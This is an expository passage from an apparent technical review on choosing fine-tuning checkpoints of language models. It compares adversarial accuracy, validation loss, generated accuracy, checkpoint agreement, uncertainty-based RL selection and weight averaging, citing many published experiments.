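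They found these peaks on the test set, so they also held out 1,000 training images and used adversarial accuracy on those images to choose a stopping point for a smaller network. The chosen checkpoint scored 53.1% on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the best checkpoint of the run. This 0.2-point gap is very small, given that accuracy on the held-out images has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The held-out set was precise enough because robust overfitting lowers adversarial accuracy by several points.

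The choice of checkpoint mattered as much as the training method. TRADES, a newer method that many researchers considered a substantial advance, had a reported adversarial accuracy of 56.6%. Rice and colleagues got 57.7% from ordinary adversarial training by using its best checkpoint. When they trained TRADES to the end, its adversarial accuracy fell to 49.4%.

Later image research partly explains the decline and shows that it does not always occur. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) attributes the decline to excessive memorisation of the training labels. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), the model trained only on the original CIFAR-10 images reached its best checkpoint before epoch 90 of 400. With 20 million generated images, the best checkpoint came at the end, and early stopping made little difference.

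### Longer adversarial training on text

Results from text experiments are less consistent, because the best stopping point depends on the attack. In *On Robust Prefix-Tuning for Text Classification*, Yang and Liu (2022) used prefix-tuning to adapt GPT2-medium to classify the sentiment of film reviews. This method leaves the language model's weights unchanged and trains only a short series of vectors placed before the input at each layer. In one experiment, they added training examples altered by PWWS, an attack that replaces words with synonyms, and tested the model after 20, 50 and 100 epochs. The table gives accuracy in percent, first on unaltered reviews and then under five attacks.

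| Epochs | Unaltered | Synonyms (PWWS) | Look-alike characters | Paraphrases | Typos and similar edits | Trigger words before every input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 87.2 | 48.1 | 42.1 | 48.1 | 47.0 | 10.4 |
| 50 | 86.8 | 55.1 | 35.0 | 44.7 | 49.4 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 91.2 | 56.6 | 23.0 | 38.6 | 45.1 | 7.9 |

Accuracy under the synonym attack was still rising at epoch 100, so these runs show no robust overfitting to the attack used in training. But accuracy fell by 19 points on look-alike characters and by nearly 10 on paraphrases. A developer would keep epoch 100 if they chose the checkpoint by accuracy on synonyms, but epoch 20 if they chose it by accuracy on paraphrases. Yang and Liu suggest that the model was overfitting to one type of altered text. If so, a developer should choose the checkpoint with a different attack from the one used in training, and use a third for the final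 test.

Yang and Liu also tried a method closer to the one used on images, which alters the numerical representation of the words during training. Stopping at 20 epochs gave slightly better robustness than stopping at 100, but lower accuracy on unaltered reviews than ordinary prefix-tuning. In contrast, *Improving robustness of language models from a geometry-aware perspective* (2022) reports that more training iterations gave stronger robustness with its own method. Its results also depended on the attack, since larger steps in adversarial training raised accuracy under TextFooler, a synonym attack, but lowered it under two other attacks.

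Research on larger models gives little guidance on when to stop. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) found that fine-tuning often made LLaMA-2 models more sensitive to adversarial inputs, and that models with 13 billion weights generally lost more accuracy under attack than those with 7 billion. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measured resistance to harmful requests instead of accuracy, and found that training stages after supervised fine-tuning reduced that resistance. Both compare finished models or whole training stages, so neither can show whether robustness peaks partway through a run. The image results are also a weak guide to when adversarial accuracy would peak in ordinary fine-tuning, because ordinary fine-tuning has no adversarial training step.

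### Attacking every checkpoint afresh

A developer who uses adversarial accuracy to decide when to stop training must choose which altered inputs to test on. The most direct option is to attack each checkpoint separately.

The amount of computation depends on the search method. Morris and colleagues compared two methods on sentences from film reviews. TextFooler's method, which ranks the words by importance and replaces them one at a time, ran the model 77 times per example on average. A genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates sets of changes, ran it about 3,200 times. On 1,000 validation examples, that makes 77,000 or 3.2 million runs for each checkpoint. An epoch of MNLI has 392,702 training examples, and training on an example takes roughly three times as much computation as running the model on it. With inputs of similar length, TextFooler's method would therefore add about 7% to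 the computation for each epoch, and the genetic algorithm would add as much as nearly three more epochs.

Fresh attacks give the fairest comparison, since each checkpoint faces changes chosen to defeat it. The score still depends on the search, though. Rice and colleagues recount that many defences for image classifiers seemed to work until stronger attacks broke them. Under the same limits on allowed changes, the genetic algorithm succeeded on 95.0% of examples and the faster search on 91.1%. A weak search may also miss more failures in some checkpoints than in others. If a search is guided by changes in the model's probabilities, it gets little guidance from a checkpoint whose probabilities are always close to 0% or 100%. An overconfident late checkpoint could then look more robust than it is. A developer can check for this by running the slower genetic algorithm on the last few candidates.

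### Reusing examples made against an older model

Attacking one older model and testing every checkpoint on the altered inputs that fooled it takes much less compute than attacking every checkpoint, because each checkpoint needs only one run per example. But, as with validation groups inferred from a biased model's errors, a checkpoint can score well just by making different mistakes from the older model.

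Suppose two checkpoints both have an adversarial accuracy of 40% under fresh attacks. The first comes from the same training run as the older model and scores 20% on the examples saved from attacks on that model. The second comes from a different seed and scores 50% on them, although it is just as easy to attack. If the older model is an early checkpoint of the same run, a stopping rule based on these scores would favour late checkpoints whether or not they are more robust.

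Results on AdvGLUE, a benchmark of altered examples from five GLUE tasks, are consistent with such a bias. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) made the benchmark's word-level examples by attacking BERT and RoBERTa models, and kept those that also fooled the models not used to create them. The table gives average scores in percent.

| Model | GLUE | AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 85.8 | 33.7 |
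| ELECTRA-large | 93.2 | 41.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 91.4 | 50.2 |
| T5-large | 90.4 | 56.8 |
| ALBERT-XXLarge | 91.9 | 59.2 |
| DeBERTa-large | 92.7 | 60.9 |

T5 scored slightly lower than RoBERTa on GLUE but almost 7 points higher on AdvGLUE, perhaps because nobody selected the examples to fool it. BERT did worse than random guessing on every task. A model that only found the examples difficult would score close to guessing, so BERT must share many errors with the attacked models, even though Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it with different seeds. ELECTRA doesn't fit the explanation for T5's score, because it scored lower than RoBERTa even though it was not one of the attacked models.

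Keeping only the examples that fool several models makes the set less specific to one of them, but it can still favour checkpoints that differ from all of those models. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) also found signs that adversarial data collection disproportionately affects the model used to collect the data. A score on saved examples is therefore best read as a check on whether known failures have gone away, and it is weak evidence about new ones.

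### Examples written by people

People can also write adversarial examples. For Adversarial NLI (ANLI), writers wrote sentence pairs to fool a model. The researchers then trained a stronger model on data that included those pairs, and the writers tried again. Paying writers is expensive, but scoring a checkpoint on the finished set takes no more computation than scoring it on any other data. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people replaced single words to fool a model. Their examples were no more natural than those of the best algorithms, but people produced them with far less computation.

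Human-written sets are also fixed, so they too favour checkpoints unlike the models they were written to fool. Wang and colleagues add that writers tend to put in as little effort as they can, which limits the variety of examples. A score on ANLI measures accuracy on difficult examples, but because ANLI pairs have no unaltered originals, it can't show whether a small change would alter the model's answer.

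Selecting checkpoints by adversarial accuracy is even riskier when scores are low. The ten models that Wang and colleagues tested on AdvGLUE got between 10% and 29% of its 193 ANLI pairs right. Random guessing among three labels would average 33%, so a barely trained checkpoint could score highest, as on the VQA-CP benchmark. A developer who selects checkpoints by ANLI accuracy should also require good accuracy on ordinary examples.

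Only about 15% of AdvGLUE's test examples come from human-written sets or expert templates. Programs altered the rest, and people checked most of those. Model rankings can differ between these parts. FreeLB, an adversarial training method, raised RoBERTa's accuracy on the ANLI pairs from 16.6% to 29.0%, but lowered it on four of the five kinds of word-level change. The official test labels are private, and the public development set is only about a tenth of the benchmark, so a developer has at most a few hundred examples for selecting an MNLI checkpoint.

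### Changes that alter the correct answer

Adversarial accuracy is computed with the original labels, which often no longer apply to the altered inputs. In an example from Morris and colleagues, TextFooler changed the description of a film from a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT's prediction changed from positive to negative. Many readers would also call the altered description negative, but the evaluation counts the prediction as an error.

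Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked 378 people to judge reviews altered by nine word-level attacks. The participants gave 71.9% of the altered reviews their original label, compared with 88.8% of the unaltered ones. They also identified 60.3% of the altered reviews as the work of a computer. For BAE and CLARE, people gave the original label only 55.4% of the time, close to guessing between two labels. But for TextFooler the figure was 85.9%, not significantly lower than for unaltered reviews.

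Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, used a stricter test. They asked people whether each word substitution preserved the meaning of the text, then estimated how often every substitution in a successful attack would pass:

$$P(\text{valid}) \approx \sum_k p_k\, v^k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of attacks that replace $k$ words and $v$ is the share of substitutions that preserve the meaning. For TextFooler, $v$ was 24%. An attack with one substitution then has a 24% chance of being valid, and an attack with three has a chance of just over 1%. Hauser and colleagues estimated that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks on BERT don't preserve meaning. Their formula treats substitutions as independent, which is only an approximation.

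The two results are compatible, since a review's meaning can change while the review stays negative. The first test is the relevant one for sentiment, because the evaluation only requires the label to stay the same. Small edits are more likely to change the label in natural language inference. Changing "film" to "films" doesn't affect whether a review is positive, but it could change whether one sentence entails another.

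Human checks of adversarial inference examples have produced conflicting results. *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (2021), which introduces an attack, reports that people gave the correct label to 91% of its altered MNLI examples. Wang and colleagues discarded about 90% of the successful examples from the attacks they tried for AdvGLUE. That figure overstates how many failed human review, because most of the discarded examples either didn't fool the other models or changed too many words. Of the examples that reached human reviewers, they dropped 30–40% because the reviewers disagreed with one another and another 20–30% because the label had changed.

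A few invalid changes can distort the score badly, because an attack needs only one success per example. If 1% of the allowed changes alter the correct label, an attack that tries 77 changes at random has a 54% chance of trying at least one that does. A checkpoint that reads every input correctly would then be scored as failing on more than half the examples, while one that ignores the changed words would pass.

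Tighter limits on the allowed changes reduce the problem. Morris and colleagues required the altered text to be closer to the original, using thresholds set by human judgments, and rejected changes that introduced grammatical errors. With these limits, TextFooler's success rate against BERT on MNLI fell from 95.1% to 14.8%. For a model with 84% ordinary accuracy, that would raise adversarial accuracy from about 4% to 72%. Under the looser limits, a program that always answers "entailment" would score much higher than BERT, because it gets about a third of MNLI right regardless of the attack. But Morris and colleagues collected human ratings only for reviews, so a developer who uses their limits on inference data should have people check a sample.

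### Models that keep their answer when the meaning is gone

Even if every change to the input is valid, adversarial accuracy rewards a model for not changing its answer. A model can therefore score well by ignoring parts of the input that matter, a failure known as excessive invariance.

Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on several tasks and then destroyed the meaning of the test inputs. When they shuffled the words of MNLI hypotheses, the model gave the same answer as before 79.4% of the time. On QQP, the figure was 88.4%. After they sorted the words of one hypothesis alphabetically, it began "back certain distinctions imperative in is looking", and the model still answered "entailment" with probability 0.97.

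When people labeled 450 inference examples that Gupta and colleagues had destroyed in nine different ways, they chose the correct label only 35% of the time, about as often as by guessing. They were right 77% of the time on the original examples.

Word overlap probably explains part of the model's behaviour. When the hypothesis was the premise's own words in alphabetical order, the model answered "entailment" 90.5% of the time. Training can also succeed without word order. A model trained only on shuffled examples was about 97% as accurate on normal MNLI examples as one trained in the usual way.

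A checkpoint that completely ignores word order would give the same answer however the words were arranged, even in HANS pairs where the order determines who paid whom. Selecting only for stable answers could therefore favour checkpoints that rely on word overlap. To prevent this, a developer can also test edits that should change the answer, such as the word swaps in PAWS.

Shuffled inputs are harder to use for selection because they have no correct label. A checkpoint that changes its answer may have detected that the text is meaningless, or may be answering at random. Gupta and colleagues removed this ambiguity by adding an "invalid" label and training on destroyed examples. The resulting model recognised 97.1% of destroyed MNLI inputs, but its accuracy on normal ones fell from 87.3% to 85.4%. With the extra label, a developer can score checkpoints on shuffled text as on any other class.

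## Choosing checkpoints of models that generate text

The checkpoints compared so far are all classifiers, which choose an answer from a short list of labels. Developers also fine-tune models to write answers, such as a worked solution to a maths problem or a reply to a customer. For these models, validation loss and accuracy can diverge further than they do for classifiers, because loss depends on the probability the model assigns to a reference answer, while accuracy depends on the answer the model writes.

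### Loss on a reference answer

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. To calculate validation loss, a program gives the model a question and its reference answer and records the probability of each reference token, given the tokens before it. The token-mean negative log-likelihood (NLL) of checkpoint $c$ is the average over all $N$ reference tokens:

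$$\mathrm{NLL}(c) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\sum_j \ln p_c(y_{ij} \mid x_i, y_{i,<j})$$

where $x_i$ is question $i$, $y_{ij}$ is token $j$ of its reference answer, and $y_{i,<j}$ are the tokens before it. Some researchers report perplexity, which is $e^{\mathrm{NLL}}$ and ranks checkpoints in the same order.

For generated accuracy, the model writes its own answer, and a program compares the final result $a_c(x_i)$ with the correct one, $a_i$:

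$$\mathrm{GA}(c) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[a_c(x_i) = a_i\right]$$

Suppose a reference solution starts with a multiplication, but the model starts with an equally valid addition 90% of the time. The first reference token then has a probability of at most 0.1 and a loss of at least 2.3, even if the model always reaches the right result. A model can also fail a problem with little effect on its average loss. If it gives the correct digit a probability of 0.4 at one point in a 200-token solution, and a wrong digit 0.5, it will write the wrong digit and probably fail the problem. The correct digit has a loss of 0.92, which adds only about 0.005 to the average over the 200 tokens.

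Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, found a large gap of the first kind. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on maths problems for 20 epochs. Perplexity on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rose to 16, so a typical reference token had a probability of about 1 in 16, but accuracy stayed above 70%. The model had memorised particular ways of writing solutions and gave other valid ones little probability.

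Whether loss is a useful criterion seems to depend on how the candidates differ. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) compared 224 fine-tuned models with 8 billion weights on tasks from four customers of their employer, Baseten. They trained each model for one epoch but varied the learning rate and batch size. For a given base model and training method, models with lower loss tended to give answers that another language model graded higher, with rank correlations between -0.38 and -0.88.

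They then trained separate models for one, two, four and eight epochs. In every case, loss was lowest by about two epochs and then rose, while the grades for the task stayed the same or improved. For one model trained on customer support, accuracy on a test of general instruction-following fell from 73% after two epochs to 34% after eight. Stopping at the lowest loss would have avoided most of that drop, even though the task grades were not getting worse. The task grades are not fully independent of training, because O'Neill and colleagues had revised the training answers until they passed the same kind of evaluation.

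### More validation data and the last checkpoint

O'Neill and colleagues compared finished runs. Chang, Zhang and Wu tested selection among the checkpoints of each run in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They used 60 runs on mathematics, covering 19 combinations of model, task and training settings, with models of 1.7 to 14 billion weights. Each run used about 2,700 training examples and produced 10, 11 or 31 checkpoints. The final tests were GSM8K, with 1,319 problems, and 500 harder problems from the MATH set.

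They compared NLL, generated accuracy and a third criterion, checkpoint agreement, which needs questions but no correct answers. For each question, the most common answer among the run's $T$ checkpoints is

$$a^*(x) = \arg\max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\left[a_t(x) = a\right]$$

where $a_t(x)$ is the answer from checkpoint $t$. A checkpoint's score is the share of questions on which it gives that answer:

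$$\mathrm{Agr}(c_t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[a_t(x_i) = a^*(x_i)\right]$$

This resembles the agreement between separately trained models, except that all the answers come from one run.

Chang and colleagues varied the number of validation examples from 32 to the full set, which had 305 to 313 examples. They also repeated the experiment with 12 new runs on commonsense questions, fixing their procedure before training began. The full validation set for these runs had 1,024 questions. The table gives differences in test accuracy in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

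| Comparison | Generated accuracy | Checkpoint agreement | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, full set against 32 examples | +0.32 (0.10 to 0.56) | +0.29 (0.11 to 0.50) | +0.05 (-0.05 to 0.14) |
| Maths, against NLL selection | +0.71 (0.25 to 1.22) | +0.85 (0.36 to 1.40) | |
| Maths, against the last checkpoint | +0.01 (-0.33 to 0.35) | +0.15 (-0.08 to 0.37) | -0.70 (-1.37 to -0.09) |
| Commonsense, full set against 32 examples | +0.87 (0.55 to 1.32) | +0.27 (0.17 to 0.37) | +0.42 (-0.22 to 1.13) |
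| Commonsense, against NLL selection | +1.05 (0.47 to 1.39) | +1.08 (0.50 to 1.50) | |
| Commonsense, against the last checkpoint | +0.09 (-0.06 to 0.22) | +0.12 (-0.03 to 0.28) | -0.96 (-1.38 to -0.26) |

Selecting by NLL did worse than keeping the last checkpoint, which requires no validation data. Neither of the first two criteria clearly beat the last checkpoint, but a paper that compared them only with NLL could truthfully report an improvement of 0.7 to 1.1 points.

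Sampling error explains much of this. If a checkpoint's true accuracy is 75%, its measured accuracy has a standard error of 7.7 points on 32 examples and 2.5 points on 310. In a larger collection of 75 runs by Chang and colleagues, the best and worst checkpoints of a run typically differed by only 3.5 points. With 32 maths examples, choosing a checkpoint by the accuracy of its generated answers gave a result 0.31 points below that of the last checkpoint, although the interval (-0.71 to 0.06) just includes zero. The additional examples mostly made up for the harm of choosing on noisy scores.

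Selection may still help even when the interval includes zero. The maths result makes an average gain of a full point unlikely, but that average combines 9 settings where choosing by generated accuracy beat the last checkpoint and 10 where it did worse. Chang and colleagues also validated 12 existing runs on 1,024 distinct GSM8K questions. Choosing by generated accuracy then beat the last checkpoint by 0.35 points, but the interval ran from -0.36 to 1.34.

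The learning-rate schedule may partly explain why the last checkpoint is hard to beat. In these runs the learning rate fell steadily, so the final updates were small. A checkpoint from the middle of a run hasn't had these small updates, so it isn't equivalent to the end of a shorter run. O'Neill and colleagues compared only one pair of models, both trained for eight epochs, one with a constant learning rate and the other with a falling one. Their losses were almost the same, but accuracy on general instructions was 15% with the constant rate and 39% with the falling one. Most of Chang and colleagues' runs lasted about three epochs, so they are weak evidence of how good the last checkpoint of a much longer run would be.

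#### Gains that disappear on new questions

Comparing every checkpoint on the test set makes selection look much more useful. In the 75 runs, the checkpoint with the best test accuracy beat the last one by 0.97 points on average. By definition, this is the selection gap of a rule that always keeps the last checkpoint. But the gap is partly due to chance, because the best checkpoint was picked for its accuracy on those same test questions.

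Chang and colleagues split the test questions in half to find out how much of the gain was luck. They picked the most accurate checkpoint on one half and compared it with the last checkpoint on each half, averaging over 200 random splits. The gain was 1.33 points on the half used for selection but 0.05 points on the other half, so almost all of it came from selecting and evaluating the checkpoint on the same questions.

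Checkpoint agreement had the same problem to a lesser degree, gaining 0.28 points on one half and losing 0.03 on the other. It uses no correct answers, but the choice still depends on those particular questions, so hiding the labels is not enough to make a test independent.

For the same reason, a small selection gap measured on a single test set may not be real. The gaps of several points on HANS and the numerical stress test are harder to dismiss, because Zhou and colleagues measured them on examples they had not used for selection.

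Chang and colleagues did not measure robustness to shortcuts in any of their experiments. Their test questions resemble the training questions, and they did not identify questions where a shortcut gives the wrong answer. The last checkpoint may score as well as any other on such tests and still be much less robust than the most robust checkpoint from the same run.

Checkpoint agreement could even favour a shortcut. Suppose 8 of 11 checkpoints follow a shortcut and give the same wrong answer to each counterexample, while the other 3 answer correctly. The most common answer is then wrong, so the 3 robust checkpoints get lower agreement scores for answering correctly.

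### Out-of-distribution accuracy during supervised fine-tuning

When the test data differ from the training data, loss can be a better criterion than accuracy. Ruan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, and with PiSSA, a variant of LoRA. They chose an epoch by validation perplexity or by validation accuracy. They then tested the chosen checkpoints on GSM8K and MATH, which resemble the training data, and on other maths and science datasets, which differ from it. The oracle rows show the epoch with the best accuracy on those other datasets. Accuracies are in percent.

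| Training | Selection | Epoch | GSM8K and MATH | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Perplexity | 2 | 51.7 | 70.6 |
| LoRA | Accuracy | 9 | 53.0 | 67.9 |
| LoRA | Oracle | 1 | 51.3 | 71.3 |
| PiSSA | Perplexity | 2 | 48.5 | 65.5 |
| PiSSA | Accuracy | 10 | 51.4 | 65.5 |
| PiSSA | Oracle | 1 | 48.6 | 68.0 |

With LoRA, the selection gap on the other datasets was 0.8 points for perplexity and 3.4 for accuracy. With PiSSA, it was about 2.5 points for both. Choosing by perplexity avoided a late checkpoint in both cases, but it improved performance on unfamiliar data only with LoRA, and it led to worse performance on familiar data with both methods.

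Ruan and colleagues recommend choosing the most accurate checkpoint within a certain range of perplexity, but do not specify how wide that range should be. They also compared epochs 3 and 10 of a LoRA run after adding a harmless opening sentence to each GSM8K question. Epoch 10 was 0.8 points better on the original questions and an average of 1.7 points worse on the altered ones. Validation accuracy on unaltered questions would therefore have favoured epoch 10, the checkpoint more sensitive to wording.

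#### A card game with a changed rule

A different maths dataset may not contain counterexamples to anything the model learned. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, used a test that comes closer to providing them. Their models had to combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the out-of-distribution test. A model can do well in training by always treating a king as 10, without learning to apply whatever rule is in force, but that habit fails under the new rule.

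With an 11-billion-weight Llama model, accuracy under the new rule peaked at around checkpoint 140 and then declined, although loss and accuracy under the old rule kept improving. Jin and colleagues also started reinforcement learning from different checkpoints of the supervised run. In this second kind of training, a model writes its own answers, a program rewards the correct ones, and training makes rewarded answers more probable. The table shows results for Qwen-2.5-7B, in percent:

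| Supervised checkpoint | Old rule | New rule | New rule after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.1 | 19.7 | 16.7 |
| 400 | 32.5 | 15.4 | 16.7 |
| 800 | 46.6 | 14.1 | 19.7 |
| 1,200 | 61.1 | 17.5 | 12.0 |
| 1,600 | 67.5 | 12.8 | 9.8 |

The new-rule scores are all consistent with a test of 234 hands, which would give each score a standard error of about 2 points. Differences between neighbouring rows could therefore be due to chance. In another supervised run on the same game, new-rule accuracy declined more clearly, from 16.2% at checkpoint 100 to 4.7% at checkpoint 1,200, while old-rule accuracy rose from 24.8% to 76.1%.

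Jin and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning restores lost ability but rarely improves a model beyond the best supervised checkpoint. For Qwen, the highest scores before and after reinforcement learning were both 19.7%. The comparison somewhat favours supervised training, because they chose the best supervised checkpoint by taking the highest of many noisy scores on the test itself.

The results also show that selecting a checkpoint only for its performance on unfamiliar data can leave a model weak at the task it was trained on. Qwen's best checkpoint under the new rule could solve only a fifth of hands under the old rule. Jin and colleagues ran a broader experiment, training on worked reasoning problems and testing science knowledge, instruction-following and safety. The original model, before any fine-tuning, had the best out-of-distribution average. A developer who wants a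 model that can do the fine-tuning task must also require a minimum accuracy on it.

#### Where to start reinforcement learning

A developer who plans both stages has to choose which supervised checkpoint to start reinforcement learning from, and the best one for this purpose may not be the one that performs best on its own. In Jin and colleagues' main Llama experiment, reinforcement learning helped only when it started from checkpoints between 420 and 1,200. Their explanation is that the model gets little information about which answers to prefer when nearly all of them earn a reward or nearly all fail to. The useful range was roughly 40% to 80% accuracy under the old rule.

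*WinDOM* (2026) reports better out-of-distribution accuracy when reinforcement learning starts earlier. It trains a model with 2 billion weights to click on the right part of a screenshot. When reinforcement learning began after 100 supervised steps, the best checkpoints had higher out-of-distribution accuracy than any comparable checkpoint from a run where it began after 900, but their accuracy on familiar data was 3 to 4 points lower. This result may be compatible with Jin and colleagues' finding, because the model already scored 70% before fine-tuning, which is within their range.

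How long the second stage should last is a separate choice. *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reinforcement learning improved both in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy on DNA and protein tasks, mostly in the first few epochs. Stopping reinforcement learning early on these tasks would mainly save computation, whereas stopping supervised training early in the card game preserved accuracy that the model lost with further training.

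### Hard training questions as a selection set

Developers can also select a checkpoint from reinforcement learning without a validation set, because the training program has already recorded the model's answers to the training questions, along with their probabilities and rewards. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) scores a checkpoint by the rewards on the questions where the model was least certain.

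They look at the last 100 training steps before each checkpoint. With 8 questions per step, that makes 800 questions, each with 8 generated answers. The uncertainty of one answer $a$ with $L$ tokens is the average negative log-probability of its own tokens:

$$u(a) = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\ln p(a^t \mid a^{<t}, s)$$

where $s$ is the question. Averaging over the 8 answers gives the question's uncertainty. The method keeps the $p$% of questions with the highest uncertainty and averages their rewards:

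$$\mathrm{Score}(c) = \frac{1}{|W_p(c)|}\sum_{s \in W_p(c)} R_s$$

where $W_p(c)$ is the set of questions that remain, and $R_s$ is the average reward for the 8 answers to question $s$. If $p$ is 3, the score depends on 24 questions.

Nguyen and colleagues trained three models with up to about a billion weights on each of three maths datasets and tested them on four benchmarks. They compared their method of choosing a checkpoint with taking the last one and with choosing by average training reward, average validation reward, or the average reward on the $p$% of questions with the highest rewards. Their method was best or tied for best in 6, 9 and 5 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark for the first, second and third training datasets. Choosing by validation reward was not best in any combination for the second dataset.

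The number of wins makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Averaged over all 36 cases, the method beat the last checkpoint by about 1.2 points. The average gain was 2.8 points on AMC 2023, but that benchmark has at most 50 problems, so one more correct answer raises the score by 2 points or more. The gain was 1.5 points on MATH-500, which wasn't an independent test because Nguyen and colleagues had used it to choose $p$. On the other two benchmarks, which are larger and weren't used to choose $p$, the average gain was only 0.2 points.

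The score is also noisy. If the average reward on 24 hard questions is 0.3 and a model usually gets all 8 answers to a question right or all 8 wrong, the standard error is about 9 percentage points. Different checkpoints also have different sets of hard questions, so one may score higher just because its questions were easier.

#### Hard questions and counterexamples

This method can select against a shortcut only if the uncertain questions include counterexamples to it, and often they would not. For example, a model might learn to add the numbers in any word problem that contains "altogether". When a problem with that word requires subtraction, the model could add the numbers anyway with high confidence. The answer would earn no reward, but the model's low uncertainty would keep the question out of the hard set.

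The counterexample might enter the hard set later, when training has weakened the shortcut and the model gives adding and subtracting similar probabilities. Once the model reliably subtracts, the question would leave the set. The score can therefore detect a shortcut during the transition, but not when the model relies on it fully or has overcome it. Counterexamples may also be too rare to affect the score much. If one question in 500 is a counterexample, the 800 questions before a checkpoint contain fewer than two on average.

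Questions that the model answers with high confidence but earns no reward for would be better candidates for counterexamples, and the same records contain them. Nguyen and colleagues compared several measures of difficulty, but not this one. Selecting questions this way would also pick up those whose reference answer is wrong, as happens when a validation set is built from a biased model's errors.

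### Averaging checkpoints

If noise makes it hard to pick the best checkpoint, a developer can avoid the choice by averaging the weights of several:

$$\bar\theta = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\theta_k, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k = 1$$

Mixing the weights of several checkpoints produces a single model that takes no more computation to run than any one of them. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025) contrasts this with an ensemble, which keeps all the checkpoints and combines their outputs. An ensemble avoids any damage from mixing weights, but running ten checkpoints takes ten times as much computation for every answer.

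Ruan and colleagues averaged the checkpoints from epochs 3 and 10 of a LoRA run, weighting them equally. The averaged model's accuracy on GSM8K was 78.5%, compared with 75.6% and 76.4% for the two checkpoints. Its average across six other maths and science datasets was 61.4%, compared with 60.2% and 58.1%. One of the six is a four-option test on which all three models scored below 18%, worse than guessing, so the scores may reflect the form of the answers more than scientific knowledge. Without that test, the averaged model still leads, with 70.0% against 68.6% and 67.4%. It improved on both checkpoints in familiar and unfamiliar tests, whereas perplexity and accuracy had each favoured only one checkpoint.

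Checkpoints don't have to be weighted equally in an average. Yu and Choi (2025), in *Parameter-Efficient Checkpoint Merging via Metrics-Weighted Averaging*, gave more weight to checkpoints with better scores on measures such as loss. Their best results were up to 5% above those of an equal average, and some also beat the last checkpoint. Validation loss still influences the result, but a small error in it changes the checkpoints' weights slightly instead of changing which checkpoint the developer keeps.

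Developers also average checkpoints at the end of pretraining, with mixed results. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that averaging the last six checkpoints, with more weight on later ones, consistently gave a stronger model than any of the six. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), averaging raised accuracy on German tests from the selected single checkpoint's 80.10% to 80.34%, but lowered it on English tests from 77.39% to 77.28%. The model's developers did not consider averaging a decisive improvement.

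Averaging works only if the models between the checkpoints are good too. Juneja and colleagues found barriers of high loss between some BERT models from different seeds, so an average across such a barrier could be worse than either model. Averaging nearby checkpoints from one run is safer. But if all of them rely on the same shortcut, the developer has no reason to expect the averaged model to avoid it. If only some of them do, the averaged model may or may not rely on it, and none of these experiments measured accuracy on counterexamples. A developer can score the averaged model on the same selection set as the other candidates.

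## What a robustness criterion must measure

The ways in which the usual criteria fail suggest five requirements for a selection set and for the rule that turns its scores into a choice:

- The set contains counterexamples.
- It also contains examples that fit the shortcut, so that a checkpoint that merely reverses it doesn't win.
- It tests more than one kind of failure.
- It has enough independent examples to tell the candidates apart.
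- The rule checks that the chosen checkpoint still does well on in-distribution data.

### Examples on both sides of a shortcut

The need for counterexamples, meaning examples that contradict a shortcut, is clearest when researchers create the shortcut themselves. *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (2020) describes models trained on versions of MNLI with an artificial shortcut. When the share of training examples that fit the shortcut rose from 60% to 90%, accuracy on the original test data fell only from 84.1% to 83.6%, but accuracy on counterexamples fell from 78.5% to 61.7%. With 10,000 ordinary validation pairs, a half-point difference could easily be noise, so a developer might miss the 17-point drop on counterexamples.

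Counterexamples alone can mislead in the other direction, as the focal-loss experiment on HANS showed. For *Looking at the Overlooked*, Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022) trained BERT-base on MNLI in four ways and reported accuracy on the two halves of HANS separately. The table gives percent accuracy, averaged over three seeds. WANLI is a set of inference pairs generated by GPT-3 and filtered by people.

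| Training | MNLI | HANS, entailment | HANS, non-entailment | HANS overall | WANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 3 epochs | 84.2 | 98.5 | 29.3 | 63.9 | 56.9 |
| Ordinary, 20 epochs | 83.4 | 99.0 | 32.6 | 65.8 | 58.0 |
| Extra epochs on forgettable examples | 82.7 | 91.8 | 55.9 | 73.8 | 59.0 |
| Product with a weak model | 80.0 | 71.6 | 62.2 | 66.9 | 71.6 |

The product method scores highest on HANS's non-entailments, the half of the examples that contradicts the word-overlap shortcut. But it misses 28% of true entailments, compared with 1.5% for ordinary training, so its overall HANS score is only 3 points higher. Part of its 33-point gain on non-entailments must come from answering "entailment" less often.

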